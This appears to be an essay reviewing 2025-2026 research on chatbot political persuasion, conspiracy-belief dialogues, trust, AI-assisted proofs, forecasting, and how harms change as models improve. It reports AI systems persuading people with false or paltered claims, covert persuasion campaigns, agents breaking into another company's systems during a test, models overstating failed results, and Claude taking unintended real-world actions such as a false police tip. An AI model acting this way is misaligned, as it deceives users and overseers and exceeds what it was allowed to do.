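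Whoever controls a popular chatbot can use it to try to persuade its existing users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. The claims were too blatant to go unnoticed, but a company could influence its users less visibly by favouring some sources or arguments over others.

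Even then, the subject has to come up in conversation. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% were requests for advice on whom to vote for. The broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. On the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built for their study, about 0.7% of conversations between early August and late September were about the midterms.

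### What a persuasive conversation can do

Experiments can measure persuasion more precisely than election results can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

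Across the conditions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. Chatting with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Evidence that political advertising has small effects is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots can be in conversation.

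The researchers also compared eight ways of arguing. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which supports the sceptics' view of personalised propaganda.

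Many of these claims were inaccurate. The researchers had a language model with web access rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

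Falsehood seems to be a by-product of this persuasion rather than its cause. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false claims did not predict how persuasive a conversation was. Telling one model to invent information also did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that a model pushed to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and then makes false claims.

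Hackenburg worked with a different team, including Wagner, to test whether people can persuade as well as AI models. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose and research the topics, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The models had the advantage because they produced more text. Their average reply contained 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached on the AI's methods.

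Marcus imagined a flood of text across the web, but in these experiments the flood comes within a single conversation. People need not be foolish to be persuaded by it, because a participant who hears twenty specific claims in nine minutes has no time to check them. They would have the same difficulty with a human expert who could talk that fast.

Language models can influence politics by getting people to act, as well as by changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The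 chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A propagandist can therefore get results without deceiving anyone, by prompting people who already agree to act.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid participants in all of these studies. Both the 2025 and 2026 papers identify getting people's attention as the main obstacle outside the laboratory, much as the sceptics had argued before the experiments.

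### Conspiracy theories in both directions

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second, a reduction of about 20%. In the first study, belief was no higher two months later.

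The paper became famous, but its data contained errors. In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening of participants did not match the paper's description, and that faulty code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a correction in September 2026. Its main analyses include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction in conspiracy belief is still about 20%.

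Later experiments support the finding. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced confidence in claims of fraud in the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims, and the firmest believers changed most. According to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), the method worked even immediately after an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when a model had little corrective evidence to draw on. Some of the original researchers worked on follow-up studies, so independent tests are especially valuable. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

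These results would be reassuring if people were persuaded only by good evidence, because a model arguing for a falsehood would then be at a disadvantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, again on a 0 to 100 scale, and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

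| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

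On average, truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and the three newer models in the table mostly followed their instructions. A fourth, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theory and argued against it instead, so belief in it fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

A single sentence instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. A model with no usable information about which claims were true could not have followed that instruction. In about one conversation in seven, the model ended up not advocating the theory at all, and in many of these it argued against the theory as it began to give accurate facts.

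But representing the truth did not make the model harmless. Most of its claims in favour of the theories were accurate even without the instruction. It chose suggestive facts and left out their context, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. For example, a model can support a claim about a plot that never existed by mentioning that a government once experimented on its citizens. A propagandist who only wants to confuse people can use a model that does not represent truth, but a model that represents many facts is more useful for convincing them.

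Two other results suggest that truth has an advantage. After the conversation, a second chatbot corrected the false claims, and participants in the first experiment then believed the theory less than they had at the start. The researchers also asked people to write a social media post about the theory. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that share by less than 9 points with any model, and the increases were not statistically significant. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to suspect, which would slow the spread of a falsehood. However, participants wrote only mock posts, because it would have been unethical to let them publish.

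### A covert campaign in everyday use

In all these experiments, someone had arranged for the conversation to happen, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when no one does. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another unknowingly received a version instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject would fit naturally. The third kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

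Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert campaign's effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

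The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its targets had encountered any mention of it, although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money. They added economic news and suggested questions to the site, and by the end 60% had encountered a mention. The mentions also had little effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people who gave it few, but their opinions did not change more.

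Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made the bias stronger would risk losing customers, and outsiders could detect the bias by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

This is the best available evidence for the sceptics, since the same technology had a large effect with a captive audience and a very small one without. It does not cover every danger, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. Velez and colleagues also studied only one policy, on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

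### Small effects on many people

Aaronson suggested that critics must think most people are fools if they expect a worthless technology to do great harm. The persuasion experiments point to a different route, in which most people do not change their minds at all. If a campaign reaches a fraction *r* of voters and makes a fraction *s* of those switch sides, then

change in the gap between the two sides = 2 × r × s

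because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Suppose that a fifth of the voters in a referendum use one chatbot, and that its owner's covert campaign makes 1% of them switch. The gap changes by 0.4 percentage points. With ten million voters, that is 20,000 people changing sides and a swing of 40,000 votes, although 99 users in 100 vote as they would have anyway. An open conversation that made 21% of people switch would have about the same total effect if it reached only one voter in a hundred.

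The calculation shows a possible outcome rather than a forecast. It assumes that the estimated effect is accurate, though the true effect might be zero. The experimenters also argued against each person's own view, whereas a campaign for one side would waste much of its effort on people who already agree. Rival campaigns would partly cancel each other out. Small effects add up to a large harm only if they push in the same direction and the contest is close, or if they continue for years.

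The danger depends more on who controls the systems people already talk to than on how gullible the public is. Persuasive models are becoming easy to obtain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a model with 8 billion weights, small enough for a laptop, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of its possible replies, which made it as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But very few organisations have an audience of hundreds of millions. Unlike a company with a popular chatbot, a small group with a persuasive model still has to find people who will talk to it.

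Costello, Pelrine and colleagues looked for traits that made participants easier to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference, and education made only a small one. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, both towards false theories and away from them, while frequent users of AI were persuaded less.

### Whether people stop trusting anything

Propaganda might do its worst damage by destroying trust, even if it persuades no one. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, published in Communications of the ACM, quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who said in 1974 that when everybody always lies, "nobody believes anything any longer". She was speaking of totalitarian governments, but the article applies her remark to societies in which easily produced falsehoods leave people unable to trust each other or their institutions. Marcus feared the same outcome.

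Such a loss of trust could be rational. Suppose a reader cannot tell genuine eyewitness reports from invented ones. If one report in a hundred is fake, the reader can be 99% confident in each, but if one in three is fake, only 67% confident. Honest witnesses then lose credibility even though the reader has never believed a fake with certainty. Guilty people can exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as artificial, a benefit known as the *liar's dividend*. Simon, Altay and Mercier find limited evidence that this helps politicians. They add that the tactic does not depend on language models, since Donald Trump was questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" recording years before ChatGPT. In their view, people's existing loyalties matter more than whether a forgery is technically possible.

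Experiments on chatbots have so far found too much trust more often than too little. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a Penn State finding that people trust more conversational chatbots more, even when their information is "ridiculously wrong". In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the model had just argued into a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. The participants did not yet know that it had misled them. Arendt's mechanism requires people to discover the lies, and a fluent chatbot makes that less likely.

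These findings concern trust in chatbots over a few minutes. They cannot rule out a decline in trust in news, courts or other people, which would take years to develop. It would also be hard to tell whether language models or something else, such as political conflict, had caused that decline. The predicted collapse of trust has a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence.

Attempts to protect people could themselves reduce trust. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, while correcting the article's content afterwards did. Simon, Altay and Mercier think alarming forecasts can similarly lower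 trust in accurate news as well as in false stories.

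## Whether more capable models do less harm

Bender and Marcus made their best-known arguments about models that developers have long since replaced. If language models do harm because they are unintelligent, more capable models should do less harm. Whether they do depends on how capable models have become and how people use models that are right more often.

### What models had done by late 2026

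On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude over several months. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. Suppose each whole number x above 1 has a chance of 1/ln x of being prime. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n never differs from the sum of these chances by much more than √n. For the numbers up to a million, the sum is about 78,627, and the actual number of primes is 78,498.

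The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Volunteers verified it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two programs compared the theorem with that statement to check that it wasn't something easier. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proven unable to accept a false one.

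Less than a month earlier, a model at OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns logic puzzles. A puzzle has n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition names an answer for each of three choices, and at least one must match. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 choices. According to the hypothesis, any method must also take time that grows exponentially with n, and computer scientists had relied on this to argue that many other problems are hard. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the statement OpenAI had verified in Lean correctly expresses the result, with a weaker bound that still contradicts the hypothesis. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed about a month later.

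The refutation has no direct practical use. Szeider calculates that the algorithm tries every combination unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

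No one had proved these results before, so the models could not have copied them from their training text. At least in mathematics, the best models no longer fit the earlier definition of an unintelligent model, which is one that cannot reason and plan in unfamiliar situations.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have achieved it alone, because a brilliant mathematician guided the work throughout. He compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. Alpöge's guidance is a good reason to give him much of the credit, but a weaker reason to call Claude unintelligent, since a good supervisor also guides a gifted student. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis,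 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), for which an internal Claude model worked out the core algorithm by itself.

The comparison with Deep Blue is also limited because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for many tasks, from programming to answering questions about voting. Claude is not equally good at all of these, so it can be intelligent and still be unreliable at some of them. In the Dewey Square Group's test, a month before Alpöge released the proof, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions.

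Some philosophers doubt that the Riemann result should be called a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, 17 million lines of code fall short, and Aaronson also expects mathematicians to need years to explain the ideas to their own satisfaction. This dispute is about what mathematics is for, and it does not affect whether the hypothesis is true or whether finding the argument took intelligence.

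### Tasks where a model need not discern truth

In December 2022, some of the computer scientists who called ChatGPT a bullshitter also wrote that it could still be extremely useful for three kinds of task: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging a program; those where truth does not matter, such as writing fiction; and those where the training text contains a source of truth, such as translation, since many web pages exist in several languages.

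Critics can best answer the record of 2026 by pointing to this list. A computer can check a proof in Lean, and a programmer can run a piece of code, so a model can succeed at either even if it often cannot tell whether its own answers are true. Marcus makes a similar argument. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, whose more than two million lines took many people years to write. Nothing comparable exists for medicine or business, where formal checking is much harder.

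As evidence for this view, Aaronson's post reports that several AI results without a Lean certificate have needed a retraction, but so far none with a certificate has. The models therefore produced false proofs as well as true ones, and people could rely on the results that Lean had checked.

A checker explains why people can trust the proofs, but not how the models found them. Suppose that a proof has 1,000 steps and the model must choose each from ten options. Guessing the whole proof at once would succeed one time in 10^1000. If a checker could show after each step whether it was the right one, the model would need at most 10,000 attempts. Lean does not give that much help. It confirms that a step is valid, but not that it helps to prove the theorem, and most valid steps do not. Claude and Alpöge had to choose a promising direction themselves.

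Code fits the list less well than proofs do. A test shows that a program works in the cases someone thought to test, and a security hole may cause no visible failure until an attacker finds it. Reviewing code also takes time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises a study that Ars Technica reported in October 2026. In the study, programmers with AI agents produced more code but did not ship more finished software, because people had to review all the code. When reviewers cannot keep up, a company must either wait or use code that no one has read.

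### Forecasting

Forecasting is harder to fit into the list. When a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election, no one can check the forecast until people have voted. Truth clearly matters to a forecast, and the training text cannot contain the result of an election that has not happened.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and programs forecast real events, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes the contest in August, when a program was in first place and a person was second. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not neutral, but the leaderboards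 support his change of mind.

Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the contest, also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the programs' score against the professionals in each round, where 0 would be a tie:

| Round | Programs' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
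| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the latest one would occur by chance about 93% of the time. However, four of the ten professionals each beat every individual program. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, so building a forecaster around a language model does not guarantee good forecasts.

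*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that developers of such a program usually take a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude and add software that guides it through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to delegate work to other copies of the model. The success therefore belongs to the whole system, and many of the facts come from the reports it reads. But the system has to work out the probability itself, by deciding which reports to believe and how much weight to give them. A program that only produced plausible text could write an equally convincing case for 40% or 70%, so it would score worse over hundreds of questions.

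A critic could reasonably reply that the training text does contain a source of truth about the future, because it records how often governments fall or central banks raise interest rates. But this reply broadens the third kind of task to include almost anything people have written about accurately. A model that can use all of that to estimate what will happen discerns a lot of truth. High scores do not show how the model works internally, but they are hard to explain if nothing in it tracks the facts.

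Even a good forecasting program is difficult to check from a single forecast. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so one failure does not show that the forecast was bad. Users have to trust the program's record instead, and as that record improves, they have more reason to act on its answers without looking further.

### Why a smarter model can do more damage in total

Aaronson asked why, if the trouble with GPT-4 was stupidity, a smarter GPT-5 would not be safer. By that logic, he added, the world should keep building larger models as quickly as possible "for safety reasons". He argued that if the signatories really thought GPT-4 was too smart, they should say so.

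The argument assumes that damage depends only on how often a model is wrong. For errors that people rely on, it depends on at least four things:

harm = uses × error rate × share relied on unchecked × cost per error

A better model has a lower error rate. It may also attract more users, earn more trust and receive more important work, and these changes push the total the other way. The following figures are invented to show how this could happen:

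| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Error rate | 20% | 2% |
| Share relied on unchecked | 10% | 40% |
| Errors relied on | 200,000 | 8 million |
| Errors relied on per 1,000 answers | 20 | 8 |
| Correct answers relied on | 800,000 | 392 million |

The better model makes a tenth as many errors per answer, but the number of errors that people rely on still rises 40-fold. To keep that number at 200,000, the model's error rate would have to fall to 0.05%. Aaronson's reasoning is right for a single answer, since the chance of relying on an error falls from 20 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000, but the total still rises when use and trust grow faster than accuracy.

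Counting only the errors is misleading. By the same figures, people rely on four correct answers for every wrong one from the weaker model, and on 49 for every wrong one from the better model. Many of these people would also have made mistakes without any model. A technology can do more damage each year while its overall benefit grows, and critics who hold the large-harm claim can accept this.

Wider use alone can increase total harm. Marcus wrote in 2023 that language models had caused few problems while only specialists knew about them. Courts dealt with far more invented citations in 2026 than in 2023, even though ChatGPT's late-2025 model invented a much smaller share of its citations than the GPT-3.5 models did. Growing use is a likely reason, although better detection has probably contributed.

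Alexis Hunt, commenting on Aaronson's post, wondered whether he was paying too much attention to tragedies and too little to statistics. Hunt expected AI to cause few disasters that anyone could clearly blame on it, but "a lot of statistics". If a thousand people each lose a day's work to a false answer, it doesn't make the news, and none of them can tell whether the total is rising.

Hunt also gave an example in which better output makes an accident more likely. An engineer who has a duty to check the plans for a building lets an AI system do it, the system misses a flaw, and the building collapses. The engineer would be unlikely to take that risk with a system that made obvious errors, such as drawing staircases that lead nowhere. Hunt blamed the engineer's neglect and wanted regulation to focus on that rather than on the size of the model. This is sensible where the law already assigns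 a duty to someone, but a better model still makes it more tempting to neglect that duty.

### When people stop checking

Reliance does not have to come from laziness or gullibility. Suppose that a lawyer needs 5 minutes to check a citation and that checking always reveals and corrects an error. If the lawyer misses an error, it costs the lawyer an hour, and it costs the judge, the clerks and the opposing lawyers ten hours between them. A lawyer who considers only their own time will check when

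error rate × 60 minutes > 5 minutes

which means when the error rate is above about 8.3%. With these invented figures, the average cost of each citation is:

| Error rate | Lawyer checks? | Cost to the lawyer | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | yes | 5 minutes | none | 5 minutes |
| 2% | no | 1.2 minutes | 12 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| 0.5% | no | 0.3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

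When the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the lawyer saves time, but the total time lost by everyone rises, even though the number of citations stays the same. The total drops below 5 minutes only when the error rate is below about 0.76%. Between that rate and 8.3%, checking would save time overall, but the lawyer has no selfish reason to do it.

The problem disappears if the lawyer bears all the consequences of an error. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and eats the result can reasonably check less as the answers improve, and will be better off. Fines for invented citations help because they make the lawyer bear more of the consequences. Making companies liable for what their AI systems write, as Schneier proposes, would have the same effect.

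Real people do not calculate so carefully, and the evidence on how they behave is mixed. The Stack Overflow and Penn State studies suggest that people can rely on a model more than its accuracy justifies. But frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, so experience may make people more careful. None of these studies tested whether people stop checking a more accurate model sooner than a less accurate one, so the rise from 10% to 40% in the illustration is an assumption.

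The errors that remain in a better model may also be harder to notice. Users get less practice at finding mistakes when a model stops making elementary ones. Asking the same model again will not expose an error that it repeats every time, and the obscure cases that newer models cite take longer to look up.

A model that tracks truth better can help people choose which answers to check, as well as making fewer errors. In the earlier example, the lawyer's model is wrong 2% of the time. If it marks one citation in ten as doubtful, and those include three-quarters of its errors, the error rate is 15% among the marked citations and about 0.6% among the rest. A 15% error rate is high enough for even a selfish lawyer to check the marked citations. The average time lost per citation, counting everyone affected, then falls from 13.2 minutes to 3.8, although the model makes as many errors as before.

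A useful warning that an answer may be wrong requires the model to have an internal estimate of whether the answer is right, as Gemma 3 does, and the developer to let that estimate reach the user. If developers train a model to sound equally sure of everything, users don't get this information, and its absence does more harm as people check answers less.

### Harms that need ability

Some harms do not come from errors. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and other computer scientists used to reassure people about AI takeover by saying that there would be plenty of warning signs first. Their examples included AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, or solving famous problems in mathematics. He writes that "the wild prophecies have come true". In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into another company's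 systems.

Saba's objection that a model cannot tell which steps of a plan have worked has little force for intrusions, because trying a password shows whether it opens the account. An agent that interprets such results correctly can adjust its plan, so better truth-tracking makes this kind of harm easier. An intrusion is still far from seizing control of a society, but a system that produces only rubbish could not carry one out.

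In other cases, a model's skill at one task hides its weakness at another. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Both fell far short, and their reports overstated what they had achieved. A fluent report of a failed experiment is more likely than a clumsy one to lead other researchers to pursue the same approach, because it takes an expert to find the problem.

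Mistakes also become more serious when a model can act. AI Forecast Ledger summarises Anthropic's account of unintended actions by Claude, which include giving Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitting incomplete visa applications on a US government website. In response, Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet. Only a model that could find and fill in the right form could make these errors, and no one would have connected a much weaker model to the web.

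A correct answer can harm people as well. One founder told Alexander, who believes him, that his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Traders on such a market win money from each other, so if the story is true, people with worse forecasts lost roughly what the program gained, and they would have lost more to a more accurate program. The amounts are small for a society, but the same advantage could matter more in larger financial markets.

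Competent models also make it easier to believe that AI will displace workers, a prediction that was hard to reconcile with the view that its output is worthless. De Toffoli and Duede mention the fear that mathematics will no longer need human mathematicians. The review bottleneck in programming suggests that displacement may be slower than the amount of code produced implies, because companies still need people to decide what to trust.

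Different harms therefore move in different directions as models get better at tracking truth:

| Harm | Likely effect of better truth-tracking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations and wrong deadlines | Falls per answer; total may rise | More people use the model and fewer check it |
| Flattery and misleading sales talk | Little change by itself | The model may know the truth already, and rewards favour another answer |
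| Spam and worthless web pages | Little change | The sender does not care whether the text is true |
| Persuasion by selected facts | Rises | A model with more accurate facts can choose more damaging ones |
| Fraud and computer intrusions | Rises | The model can tell which steps have worked |
| Decline of public question-and-answer sites | Rises | More people get good answers in private |
| Loss of paid work | Rises | Employers need less human labour for each task |

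The table leaves out the safeguards developers add, which can reverse some of these effects. GPT-5.2, for example, usually refused to promote conspiracy theories that other new models argued for persuasively and often inaccurately.

More capable models can also lead to stronger defences. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that when AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, people discovered a series of flaws in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent would exploit a flaw instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen any agent do this unless asked. He and others responded by building more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof of its own soundness. Alpöge released the Riemann proof just after Breitner created con-leche, and volunteers used it to verify the result. Courts can use similar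 software to confirm that a cited case exists, but a judge still has to read the case to know whether a brief describes it fairly.
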